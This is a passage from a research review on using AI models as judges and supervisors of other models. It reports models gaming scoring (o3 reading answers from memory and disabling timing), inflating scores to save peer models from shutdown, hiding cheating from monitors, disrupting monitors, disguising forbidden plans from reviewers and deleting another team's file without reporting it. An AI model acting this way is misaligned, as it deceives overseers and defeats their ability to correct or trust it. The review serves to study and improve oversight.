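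The story result is now doubtful. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the training code cut the stories so short that about 88% of the questions could not be answered from the remaining text. The preference model was not given the stories, so it could reward only arguments that sounded right. Wen's team replied that limited information was part of the design, because real raters have limited information too. Chandna and colleagues reran one of the three experiments with full stories, a newer base model and different prompts, and training then raised accuracy above 70%. The reward hacking disappeared even when they kept the shortened stories and made only the other changes, so the original result seems to depend heavily on the setup. They did not repeat the tests on people, and they doubt that similar flaws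 explain most of the programming result.

### Agreement in newer data and in scoring rules

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) counts only inappropriate agreement as sycophancy, whereas many other measurements also count agreement with users who are right. Its AI grader uses a verdict on whether the user's claim holds up, rates the answer on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation, and flags any answer that fails to challenge a claim that needs it. On 299 test answers, the grader matched the majority verdict of three of the researchers 92% of the time.

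By this measure, raters seem to prefer agreement only weakly. In the data of Bai and colleagues, the winning answer was more agreeable than the losing one in 35.5% of comparisons and less agreeable in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 percentage points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena votes and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, a newer dataset with raters from five countries. In many of these cases the user was right, so agreeing was appropriate. The exceptions depend on who is rating and what they are asked to do. When a user made an invalid claim about morals or relationships, Chatbot Arena voters favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment raters slightly favoured the less agreeable one.

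An AI judge can also introduce a bias towards sycophancy through its scoring rules. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude Opus to write rules for rewarding values such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. The rules for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". They then trained copies of a small Llama model on a judge's scores, using the rules for one of 20 values or for its opposite. After 1,000 training steps, the copies trained towards the values agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time on average, compared with 36.9% for those trained towards the opposites. The difference was in the same direction for all 20 values and was still growing when training stopped.

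A difference of three points is small, and the researchers had deliberately picked values that seemed likely to produce it. Twenty randomly chosen values shifted agreement in both directions. Still, the experiment exposes a gap in the argument from training, because a judge can learn what people value but apply it badly. Claude Opus was right that people value support and harmony, but it turned some of these values into rules that penalise telling people they are wrong.

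On prompts written to elicit inappropriate agreement, sycophancy rates for 14 models from several developers ranged from 0.18% to 47.88%. All 14 had gone through some form of alignment training, so such training alone is very weak evidence of how sycophantic a model is. Severe sycophancy also occurs outside experiments. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it flattered users.

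A one-paragraph profile of the user, placed just before the question, raised inappropriate agreement in every model, by 7 points on average. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of someone else made little difference. Without a profile, the models agreed inappropriately 34.2% of the time with users who seemed closed to disagreement, against 14.0% with users who seemed open to it. These results come from conversations with users, but an AI judge could face similar pressure if its prompt describes the person who wants the evaluation and what that person hopes to hear.

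### Lenient verdicts

A judge can be too lenient even when nobody in the conversation has given an opinion of the work. In *OSReward*, judges deciding whether agents had completed computer tasks wrongly accepted failures about three times as often as they wrongly rejected successes. The strongest judges did so about twice as often. The judges relied much more on the agent's own account than on the screenshots, so they tended to miss failed attempts that ended with a claim of success. The monitor in the PyPI case had a similar weakness, and AI auditors sometimes adopt the view of the agent they are auditing.

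Code judges have a related problem. According to *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), they give too much credit for clear names, tidy structure and helpful comments, and too little weight to faults that can be found only by working out what the program will do. Human raters with little time could easily make the same mistake, so preference data may be one source of the bias.

Telling a judge what will happen after its verdict can also make it more lenient. *Context Over Content* (2026) tested DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2.5-72B on answers to harmful requests. When told that the verdict could lead to the judged model being retrained or decommissioned, all three called fewer answers unsafe. For one class of answers, the relative drop averaged about 17% across the affected comparisons. The largest drop came when DeepSeek-R1 was given a prompt about deployment, which the researchers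 had expected to make judges stricter. It called 23.3% of answers unsafe, down from 33.1%. These are older models, and newer ones may react less.

Not all judges are lenient, though. GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku were fairly strict in *OSReward*. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a preregistered study of essay marking, found that judges differed greatly in severity, much as untrained human markers do. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) compared 60 combinations of model, prompt and settings on a classification task. Average accuracy was 96.5%, and no combination fell below 92.7%, but some were much more lenient than others. Two judges that differed only in the underlying model disagreed on 36.5% of the ambiguous items. If preference training always made judges lenient, their errors should lean that way far more consistently.

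### When the judge did the work itself

Coding assistants often write a code change and then review it in the same conversation. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, tested whether sharing a conversation affects the review. In the control condition, a model rated work that the user provided as text in a new conversation. In the other conditions, the same work appeared in the model's own earlier turn, or the model wrote and rated it in a single turn.

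They tested ten models, mainly on four datasets:

- patches for real software bugs, which the researchers could check by running tests
- patches with security holes, which the models had written after reading instructions planted in the code
- 200 ready-made computer-use scenarios, about half of them involving phishing or scam emails
- simulations in which a model with access to email could leak confidential documents

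When GPT-5 rated its own patches in a fresh conversation, it scored a randomly chosen working patch above a randomly chosen failing one 99% of the time. This fell to 92% when the patch was in its previous turn, and to 89% when it wrote and rated the patch in the same turn. The bias mostly raised the ratings of failing patches, which a reviewer needs to catch.

The effect on decisions could be larger. In one setting, a judge was five times as likely to approve a patch that followed a planted instruction. In the email simulation, Claude Opus 4 sometimes gave a leak a risk score of 9 or 10 out of 10 in a fresh conversation, but 0 when the leak appeared as its own action. Large swings in the opposite direction were five to ten times rarer. Giving a model more room to reason did not consistently help.

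Telling a model "you wrote this" hardly changed its ratings. In a fresh conversation, a model's average rating of an insecure patch typically stayed within half a point out of ten, whether the prompt attributed the patch to that model, to another model or to nobody. Putting the patch in an earlier turn often didn't produce the bias either. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's patches as if it had written them, it still ordered 99% of pairs correctly. In the coding tests, the bias was strongest when the work appeared in the model's own turn and the model had actually produced it. Khullar and colleagues infer that models recognise their own work in some way.

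Ordinary tests can easily miss this. To compare judges fairly, testers normally show every judge the same fixed set of examples, usually written by people or other models. Suppose a judge rates the failing patches in such a set at 5 or below and the working ones at 8 or above, so the developer approves anything rated 7 or higher. When the judge reviews its own patches, it rates failing ones two or three points higher, and some get through. The test couldn't reveal this because the judge hadn't written any of the patches in it. A fixed test can even suggest the opposite bias. In a side experiment with ready-made essays, seven of the ten models were on average harsher on text presented as their own.

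The tasks in these experiments were short and the researchers induced much of the bad behaviour, so the size of the effect in long real projects is unknown. The experiments also don't show that preference training causes the effect. Khullar and colleagues suggest that training models to act as coherent agents may distort their evaluations, much as people who have committed to a plan tend to defend it.

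### Preference for a model's own text

Self-preference is a different bias, in which a judge comparing several texts favours its own. A strong model may prefer its own answers because they are better, which makes this bias harder to measure. Researchers therefore look at cases where the judge prefers its own answer even though that answer is wrong.

When a judge prefers its own wrong answer to a correct one, the cause may be uncertainty rather than self-preference. A judge that got a question wrong probably finds it hard, and may be nearly guessing when it compares the answers. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) separates the two explanations by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer. If, hypothetically, a judge picked the wrong answer 40% of the time when that answer was its own and 35% of the time when it was another model's, only the extra five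 points could be self-preference. With this control, part of the bias reported in earlier studies turned out to be uncertainty.

Some self-preference appears to be real. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) tested judges that marked answers against specific criteria, which should leave less room for taste. One theory is that judges prefer text they find easy to predict, and their own writing is the easiest. To test this, the study compared judges' own answers with equally predictable answers from other models. On its measure, where 1 means no self-preference, the judges still scored 1.48 on programming problems but only 1.03 on medical questions. Predictability therefore can't fully explain the self-preference on programming problems.

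Other recent judges showed no such bias. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) used GPT-5.4 Mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to label sycophancy in other models' reasoning, with Gemini 3 Flash deciding when they disagreed. The researchers found no systematic preference in the panel for the judges' own model families. Majority voting may have cancelled out some individual biases, since the first two judges disagreed on about a fifth of the cases.

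### When a low score means shutdown

Yujin Potter, Dawn Song and colleagues at UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz studied whether judges would give high scores for a more troubling reason, to protect another model. They gave seven leading models tasks at a fictional company in which doing the job honestly would get another model shut down. In one task, the judge scored the other model's answers, which were bad enough to fall below the threshold for shutdown. *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that judges sometimes inflated the scores to keep the other model above the threshold, though nobody had asked them to protect it. Gemini 3 Pro invented elaborate technical reasons for marking wrong answers as correct. Some models inflated the scores only when they thought nobody was watching. Claude Haiku 4.5 openly refused, arguing that the other model deserved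 an appeal.

The argument would count this as a failure of honesty, because the judge could tell that the answers were wrong. Real alignment judges may face similar stakes, since a bad result can lead a developer to retrain or withdraw a model. Not every model behaves this way. Yang ran a separate shutdown experiment on four models in *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation* and sorted their behaviour into three profiles, one of which was full compliance.

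A later replication with five of the original models confirmed the general pattern and the finding that judges protect a model more when they have a record of working well with it. The size of the effect is much less certain. The replication's figures for Gemini 3 Flash differed from the originals by more than 20 percentage points, and Potter's team also got different figures when it reran that model.

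The replication then replaced the AI colleague with a human employee whom the company would fire after a low score. Across four models, protection did not differ significantly between the human and the AI. This is good evidence against models being loyal to other AIs just because they are AIs, although the small samples could have missed a modest difference.

Another explanation is overextended kindness. Alignment training teaches models to avoid harming people, and they may apply this to anyone their verdict could hurt. Claude Haiku's plea for an appeal fits this well, and the Berkeley team lists an overgeneralised concept of harm among the possible causes. But general kindness doesn't explain why judges do more for trusted colleagues. Models might also be playing a role or imitating the many stories in which people protect their friends. If it is kindness, it extends mainly to the party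 being judged. In *Context Over Content*, the judges also became more lenient when the prompt mentioned deployment, but a judge that cared equally about the public should have become stricter.

In OLMo 3 7B, a small model with public training checkpoints, the combined rate of score inflation and other protective behaviour was 16.3% before training on preference comparisons, 17.5% after it, and 15.1% in the final model. Training on comparisons therefore neither created nor removed the tendency in this case. The model may still have learned it earlier in alignment training, because the first of those checkpoints had already been trained on example conversations. The untrained model couldn't be tested for comparison because it couldn't use the tools that the test required.

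### What new prompts and fresh contexts can fix

A fresh context works best against self-attribution bias. GPT-5 judged its own patches almost perfectly when they arrived as text from a user, so a developer can avoid most of the problem by starting a new conversation for each review. This costs more because the judge has to read everything again.

Leaving information out of the prompt should help with some other biases. A judge can't defer to a user's opinion it hasn't seen, or protect a model from retraining it hasn't been told about, though it may guess the stakes from the task. Dietrich (2026), in *From Safety Risk to Design Principle*, proposes hiding model names from an AI supervisor, but has not tested this. Names mattered little in the experiments of Khullar and colleagues, while *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reports that labelling work as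 the judge's own or as another's can bias the judge in both directions. Hiding names takes little effort, so it seems worth doing anyway. Dietrich also suggests running the same cases with and without signs of monitoring, which could expose a judge that is honest only when it thinks people are watching.

| Bias | Change that may help | What can remain |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the user | Leave out the user's profile and opinion; ask for the truth | Agreement that the scoring rules themselves reward |
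| Leniency on the judge's own work | Review in a fresh conversation | Preference for its own style |
| Preference for its own text | Use a judge from another family | Errors that both families share |
| Leniency when stakes are high | Leave out the consequences and any shared history | Stakes that the judge can infer |
| Trust in an agent's own account | Show the actions without the account | The judge loses any honest admissions |
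| General leniency | Give more detailed instructions; compare with known cases | Differences between models on ambiguous cases |

Instructions can also change the standard a judge applies. Sharma and colleagues made Claude 2's preference model less sycophantic by adding a request for truthful answers to the start of the conversation. When picking the best of 4,096 answers from a model told to flatter, the preference model without that request chose a sycophantic answer for about 75% of the hardest misconceptions, compared with about 25% for a perfect judge. Across all the misconceptions, the request made its picks somewhat more truthful. Detailed prompts made judges stricter in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, but strictness helps only if the judge was too lenient before. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* recommends asking for the reasons before the score, because a model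 that gives the score first tends to justify it afterwards.

Starting a fresh conversation does not remove a bias in the judge's own standard. To find such a bias, developers have to test the judge on cases whose correct verdict they already know. *LLM Judges as Raters* puts the cost of measuring a judge's severity at a few hundred dollars, but developers would need to repeat the measurement regularly because providers sometimes change or withdraw a model without notice.

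## Experiments on reward hacking

A judge that does well on cases with known answers can still go wrong when developers train another model to get high ratings from it. That model may learn to reward hack by producing work that the judge overrates, even if the judge is honest. The models that developers use as judges also cheat on some of their own tasks, so it isn't obvious that they can be trusted to catch cheating in other models.

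### When a model learns to please its judge

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how the quality of a model's answers changes as their scores from an imperfect judge rise. Having people rate every answer would have cost too much, so the researchers used a large preference model instead and treated its "gold" scores as the truth. They trained smaller preference models on comparisons labeled by the large one and used these smaller models as the judges.

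The simplest way to please a judge is best-of-n sampling, in which a model writes n answers and keeps the one with the highest score. Gao and colleagues found that the gold score then follows a simple curve:

R = d(α − βd)

R is the average gain in gold score over the original model. The distance d measures how far the chosen answers have moved from what the model would normally write. It is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. For best-of-n, the KL divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n. The constant α sets how quickly the gold score rises at first, and β sets how quickly the gains diminish.

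Suppose, for illustration, that α is 1 and β is 0.25. The gain peaks at 1 when d = α/(2β) = 2, which means picking the best of about 147 answers. Picking the best of six gives a d of about 1 and a gain of about 1 × (1 − 0.25) = 0.75. Picking the best of 22,000 gives a d of about 3 and a gain of about 3 × (1 − 0.75) = 0.75, the same as for six. The judge's own score keeps rising throughout, so a developer who looked only at that score would think picking from 22,000 worked best.

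Gao and colleagues chose the formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000. With reinforcement learning, the curve becomes R = d(α − β ln d), with different values of α and β. This curve also rises and then falls, but reinforcement learning moves a model much further from its starting point for the same gain.

Gao and colleagues think the fall happens mainly because the search reaches answers unlike those the judge learned from. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the judge may give high scores to answers that are far too long. The fall was smaller with larger judges, which had a smaller β. Collecting fresh comparisons during training should also help. Under some simplifying assumptions, the formula predicts an extra gain of βd ln k if a developer splits training into k rounds and retrains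 the judge for each. This fits Irving's worry about a judge that stays the same while the model it grades improves.

The problem seems to persist in some newer methods that train a model directly on comparisons, without a separate preference model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the curve for reinforcement learning fits these methods well too, with GPT-4's preferences as the measure of quality.

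In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) calculated how much extra data helps. In their model, the achievable gain grows roughly as √min(K, ln M), where K is the permitted KL divergence, or d², and M is the number of comparisons. A judge trained on few comparisons can identify only a limited number of good answers, so searching harder stops helping once K exceeds about ln M. Because of the logarithm, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √ln M by only about 40%. In experiments over that range, the best gold score achieved with each judge closely followed the predicted curve, even when the researchers added enough noise to flip a third of the labels. For the smallest judges, a plain logarithm fitted about as well.

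Both groups treated a preference model's scores as the truth, so their curves don't account for mistakes that human raters make. Gao and colleagues warn that their models weren't capable enough to manipulate a judge deliberately, and that the curves may not hold for models that are. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) adds that a model trained on an AI judge's scores can inherit that judge's blind spots as well as exploit them.

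For the argument from training, this means a judge's accuracy isn't fixed, which also follows from the regret theorem of Fluri, Lang and colleagues. After training a model on a judge's verdicts, the developer has to test the judge again on that model's work, against verdicts from another source.

### A bias that comes with better answers

A judge can also strengthen a bias without making any mistakes. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) built a model whose good answers tended to contain an irrelevant feature (the word "AI" in the main experiment), while its bad answers usually didn't. GPT-4.1 then ranked the answers by helpfulness and harmlessness, and put the good ones first. The researchers trained a preference model on these rankings and used it to train the original model further. The share of answers containing "AI" rose from 19% to 100%.

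When two answers were otherwise similar, GPT-4.1 preferred the one without the word "AI" 79% of the time. But a comparison records only which answer won, and the preference model learned to reward the word along with the quality. On similar pairs, the preference model favoured the answer containing "AI" 77% of the time. The researchers used best-of-n sampling to produce the same kind of amplification with more worrying biases, such as sexism, promotion of particular brands, and a concern for the model's own survival.

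Consulting more judges would not have prevented this. When GPT-4.1 ranked a biased answer best and an unbiased one worst, Google's Gemini 3 Pro agreed 99.8% of the time and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 agreed 99.4% of the time, though their full rankings correlated with GPT-4.1's at only about 0.5. People recruited online also favoured the biased answers. All of these judges were right, because the biased answers really were better, so there was no shared error for more independent judges to avoid.

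Even preference models with no bias of their own amplified the feature when the researchers used them to select answers. This depended on the link between bias and quality, since the bias stopped growing when biased and unbiased answers were equally good. A weak link was enough to raise the share of biased answers from 11% to 33%. The researchers created these links on purpose, and they say it is an open question whether ordinary training produces them. It seems plausible that it sometimes would. For example, if a model's most capable answers also tend to ask for more access to a user's files, judges who reward capability will reward those requests too.

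The remedy may be to ask the judge whether an answer shows a specific bias. Hahm and colleagues used an AI judge to check answers for several of the biases, and it could do this because they told it what to look for. A judge asked only which answer is better isn't prompted to mention a bias, even one it could easily recognise.

### Recognising a cheat while committing it

Models also cheat on tasks where a program, not a judge, assigns the score. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do on their own, describes many examples. In one, OpenAI's o3 had to write a fast program for a graphics chip. It wrote code that searched the scoring system's memory for the correct answer and returned it. It also disabled the step needed to time the program properly. As a result, the program appeared almost infinitely fast.

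When METR then asked o3 whether this plan fitted the user's intention, o3 answered "no" ten times out of ten. On some other tasks, it reliably answered that its cheating was what the user wanted, so it didn't always identify the problem. But in the clear cases, o3 cheated even though it had the knowledge that an AI judge needs.

METR suggests this has to do with how developers train models. Reinforcement learning on automatically scored tasks rewards whatever gets a high score, including cheating that the scoring program misses. Alignment training mostly happens in other settings, such as conversations. METR's tests look more like the scored tasks, so o3 may have behaved as its training on those tasks taught it to. If so, saying that o3 went through alignment training describes only some of the training that shaped its behavior.

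Telling o3 not to cheat had almost no effect on one task, and it still planned to cheat in 14 of 20 attempts when the prompt presented the work as helping scientists with real consequences. More recent models seem to respond better to instructions. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models a set of cybersecurity problems, and the strictest instructions cut the rate of cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%, although four models cheated more under stricter instructions. The prompt spelled out the rules, so the models that still cheated probably weren't ignorant of them.

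In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had models break into a simulated system to find a hidden code while staying within set limits. Every model tried to cheat in some runs, for example by searching the internet for the solution or attacking the system that ran the test. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports rates including 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 14.1% for GPT-5.4, over 475 runs each. When AISI asked the models about their conduct afterwards, they described the cheating as wrong less than half the time.

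The apparent decline from o3's ten out of ten may be due to the different questions. METR asked about one specific plan, while AISI asked models to volunteer anything suspicious they had done. A model could fail AISI's question because it didn't think its action was wrong, which is plausible in a task that requires hacking, or because it was unwilling to admit what it had done. AISI thinks some of the answers may reflect a real misunderstanding. Giving the same records to fresh copies of each model, as Anthropic did after the PyPI incident, would help distinguish a failure to recognize wrongdoing from dishonesty.

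The models' written reasoning was inconclusive. It often didn't mention the cheating, but in some runs a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway.

### How much alignment training predicts

If alignment training reliably taught models to respect what users want, we would expect models that have been through it to cheat at similarly low rates. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, allows a rough check by recording how often 20 models cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes the tracker's 25 scenarios, where cheating includes tampering with the scoring and crossing boundaries that an agent should respect. For example, one agent that had to free up space in a shared file store deleted a large file that another team was still using, and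 finished without reporting the deletion.

The table combines figures from the tracker with others from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
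| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

All of these models went through some form of alignment training, but the worst cheated almost 80 times as often as the best. Knowing only that a model had such training is therefore little help in predicting whether it will cheat in one run in a hundred or in most runs. Knowing the developer helps more, since the seven models that cheated least came from OpenAI and Anthropic. But even among Google's three models in the table, the highest cheating rate was nearly eight times the lowest.

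These figures don't show that alignment training fails to reduce cheating, because they don't compare versions of one model with and without it. The low rates at the top of the table suggest that some developers have found training that works. AISI saw no clear relationship between cheating and capability in its own tests, and concluded that the details of training, including alignment training, matter a great deal. Knowing that a model had alignment training is therefore informative only if we also know what kind.

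A model's rate of reward hacking also depends heavily on the tasks. METR detected cheating in 0.7% of o3's runs on one large collection of tasks, but in every run on one task from another collection, where the model could read the whole scoring program. A low score on Gray Swan's scenarios is good evidence about similar scenarios and weaker evidence about anything else.

### Cheating that hides or spreads

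METR warned in 2025 that penalising a model when a judge catches it cheating could teach it to cheat in ways the judge can't see. It cited work at OpenAI in which some models responded to such training by cheating more subtly, which made them harder for the monitor to catch. In the worst case, METR thought, a model could learn to leave any reasoning about misconduct out of what it writes down.

A judge that relied on the written reasoning would then report a large improvement. It could be honest and good at recognising any shortcut the model described, and still be wrong about the trend. METR suggests that it is safer to use the same judge to find the loopholes, and then fix the scoring program without punishing the model. That removes the reward for cheating and gives the model less reason to hide it.

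Learning to cheat on one kind of task might make a model dishonest in general, which would make its verdicts on alignment suspect too. Anthropic reported in 2025 that models which learned to cheat on its coding tasks also misbehaved in unrelated tests. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, tried to reproduce this at AISI with four open models. They taught the models about three ways to cheat, either in the prompt or through about 70,000 made-up documents, and trained them on programming problems where these cheats would work.

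All four models learned to cheat under most settings when the prompt described the cheats and told the models not to use them. With the documents alone, the two Olmo models learned to cheat, but OpenAI's two GPT-OSS models did not.

The spread to other conduct was much less consistent. In one of the worst cases, an Olmo model framed a colleague in 65% of trials, but gave misaligned answers to a set of general questions only 2.5% of the time. The largest GPT-OSS model barely changed in one setting and became significantly better behaved in another. Cheating on programming problems can therefore lead to serious misconduct, but a developer can't assume that it will. The open models and training methods differ from Anthropic's, which might explain some of the difference in results.

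Golechha and colleagues also found that the original study's AI judges, which had worked well on Claude, sometimes marked gibberish, confusion or academic discussion from smaller models as misaligned. They replaced these judges with Claude Opus 4.6 and a stricter definition, which changed the measured rates. Research on whether cheating spreads therefore already relies on an AI's judgement of what counts as misconduct.

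The models did not have to judge anything in any of the tests. The closest test measured whether a model would disrupt a monitor, which the trained models did in 1% to 18% of trials. Disrupting a monitor directly threatens oversight, but a model that would do so might still give accurate verdicts when it has no reason not to.

### Measuring detection separately from conduct

A defender of AI judges can reply that a model that cheats may still be good at catching cheating. A model can earn a high score by cheating on a task, but it gains nothing as a judge by overlooking cheating in another model's record. As a judge, o3 would use the same knowledge that it ignored while working.

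METR's own methods offer a little support for this. To find cheating on one set of tasks, METR used Claude 3.7 Sonnet as a monitor, even though it had also seen that model cheat. It compared the monitor with manual inspection of runs that had suspiciously high scores. Together, the two methods found five real cases in a batch of runs by an older model. The monitor caught four, including two that manual inspection missed. Five cases are very few, and both methods may have missed others. The monitor also raised a great many false alarms, so people had to review everything it flagged. But METR had made little effort to improve the monitor's prompt, and thought a much more accurate monitor was feasible.

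So conduct is a poor guide for choosing a judge. In an invented example, a developer has 1,000 records, 50 of which contain cheating, and two candidate judges with the same rate of false alarms. The first judge cheats in 1% of its own tasks and detects 60% of cheats, so it would miss 20 of the 50. The second cheats in 50% of its own tasks but detects 90% of cheats, so it would miss five. A developer who relied on Gray Swan's scores would choose the wrong judge. Good conduct and good detection may well go together in practice, but the developer has to measure both to find out.

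Missing cheating, or flagging it wrongly, can greatly change an evaluation's result. In June 2026, METR estimated the length of task that GPT-5.6 Sol could complete half the time, measured by how long the task would take a person. eWeek reported in July 2026 that the estimate was 11.3 hours if METR counted suspected cheating as failure, and over 270 hours if METR counted it as success. METR considered neither figure robust.

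Measuring how well a judge detects cheating requires records where the cheating is already known. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) builds tasks with loopholes and uses a program to check whether an agent has exploited them. This measures how often models cheat without relying on an AI judge. The resulting records could also be used to test judges, but only on the kinds of cheating that the designers thought of. Trials of AI auditors measure detection more directly, with mixed results.

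The weak point in the defender's reply is that a model can also cheat at reviewing. A judge that has to check forty files might read five and report that all forty are fine. A model that habitually takes shortcuts could do this even if it recognises every cheat it reads, and developers may train in the habit if they reward judges for fast or confident reports. A test of detection should therefore hide some known cheats deep in long records, and developers should check the judge's log to see whether it opened the files it claims to have read.

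## Trials of models that supervise, train or audit other models

Researchers can also test a model as a supervisor by comparing its results with answers they already have. This directly measures the ability they would otherwise try to infer from the model's alignment training, but only on tasks with known answers.

### Weak teachers and strong students

People may one day have to train models more capable than they are, using feedback that contains mistakes. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov et al., 2023), from the OpenAI project that Leike and Sutskever led, simulated this with a small model in place of the people. The researchers trained the small model on correct answers to a task, had it label new examples, and trained a much larger model on those labels, mistakes included. They also trained a copy of the larger model on correct answers to see how well it could do without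 the mistakes.

They measured success by the share of the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (best accuracy − teacher's accuracy)

The student is compared with its teacher and with a copy of itself trained on correct answers, whose accuracy counts as the best. Suppose the teacher gets 60% right, the copy gets 80% and the student gets 72%. The student has recovered 12 of the 20 points between the teacher and the copy, so its performance gap recovered (PGR) is 0.6. A student that copied all its teacher's mistakes would have a PGR of 0.

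Students nearly always beat their teachers. On 22 standard language tasks, the largest students often recovered more than half of the gap. With the smallest teacher they recovered about 25%, but this rose to nearly 80% when training also rewarded the student for confidence in its own predictions, even when those predictions contradicted the teacher's labels. Results on chess puzzles were good when the teacher was nearly as large as the student and poor when it was much smaller.

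The third task was reward modelling, where the student had to predict which of two answers ChatGPT's human raters preferred. Students usually recovered only about 10% of the gap, and almost never more than 20%. In the example above, a PGR of 10% would raise accuracy from 60% to 62%. Training a series of models of increasing size, each on the previous one's labels, helped with chess but not with reward modelling. An AI judge's work is much more like reward modelling than chess.

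Larger students copied fewer of their teachers' mistakes, which supports the hope that a capable model can learn what its supervisors meant despite their errors. But rewarding confidence helps only if the student is already right, and would entrench the error if the student were confidently wrong about what people value. Burns and colleagues also point out that their models had read a great deal of human writing at the level they needed to reach, while future models won't have comparable examples of superhuman work.

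### Automated alignment researchers

By 2026, models could do this kind of research themselves. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues asked nine agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 to find better ways of training a strong model on a weak one's labels. The strong model's main task was again to predict which of two chat answers is better. Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 after five days (800 hours of combined work), which cost about $18,000.

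The figure of 0.97 is probably too high, because the agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked. Some tried many random starting points and kept the one that happened to score highest. Some worked out correct answers by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the score went up. On a programming task, agents ran the code to see whether it worked, so they didn't need the weak teacher. On a mathematics task, they noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually correct. The researchers hadn't predicted any of these tricks, and after they patched the system, the agents found new ones.

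New tasks are a better test of the methods. The agents' best method also worked on mathematics and programming, while a second worked on mathematics but failed on programming. The researchers then tried another of the stronger methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. The gain was half a point, which could be due to chance. They suspect they hadn't drawn out the model's knowledge well enough, but it is still unclear whether such discoveries carry over to the models that matter most.

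In a second study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents try to repair misbehaviour in other models. They chose ten failures, including sycophancy, deception and reward hacking, and picked small open models that exhibited them. For each failure, five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 read the literature, proposed training methods and tested them on three to five benchmarks. The score was a geometric mean, so a method had to improve every benchmark to score above zero. The agents never saw the test questions, and a separate check rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

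The researchers also kept one benchmark per failure secret from the agents. The sycophancy one used a different dataset, in which a simulated user kept insisting on a false claim over several turns. The top-ranked method beat the untrained model on the secret benchmark for all ten failures. Methods also kept their benefit on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. This is good evidence that the agents had changed the behaviour and not just learned the benchmarks, at least for failures that people already know how to measure.

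Twenty-eight researchers with experience in AI safety each spent up to eight hours developing ideas for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. On three of the seven, no human idea that passed the abilities check scored above zero, which isn't surprising when a first attempt has to improve several benchmarks at once. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the people couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. They also report that agents given a human idea to start from did no better than agents that chose their own direction.

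The check on general abilities was also loose, because the samples were so small that it could detect only drops of at least roughly 11 to 13 percentage points. The repaired models became worse at following precise instructions in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them.

Apart from the benchmarks, the evidence of success came from Petri, an automated audit of the kind that Leike relies on, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as both auditor and judge. It rated the repaired models safer in almost every comparison. Some of the benchmarks used fixed scoring rules, so the result doesn't depend entirely on Claude's judgement. Still, if Claude models all fail to recognise some kind of deception, agents built on Claude could leave it in place and the audit would miss it.

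The same problem affects the reported rate of cheating. A monitor flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods, or 2.4%, and none of these was among the methods the researchers reported. In most cases an agent reran an unchanged method in the hope of a lucky score, but some agents disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the reviewer. Claude Opus 4.8 confirmed the cases, and the agents were built on the same model, so the true rate could be higher.

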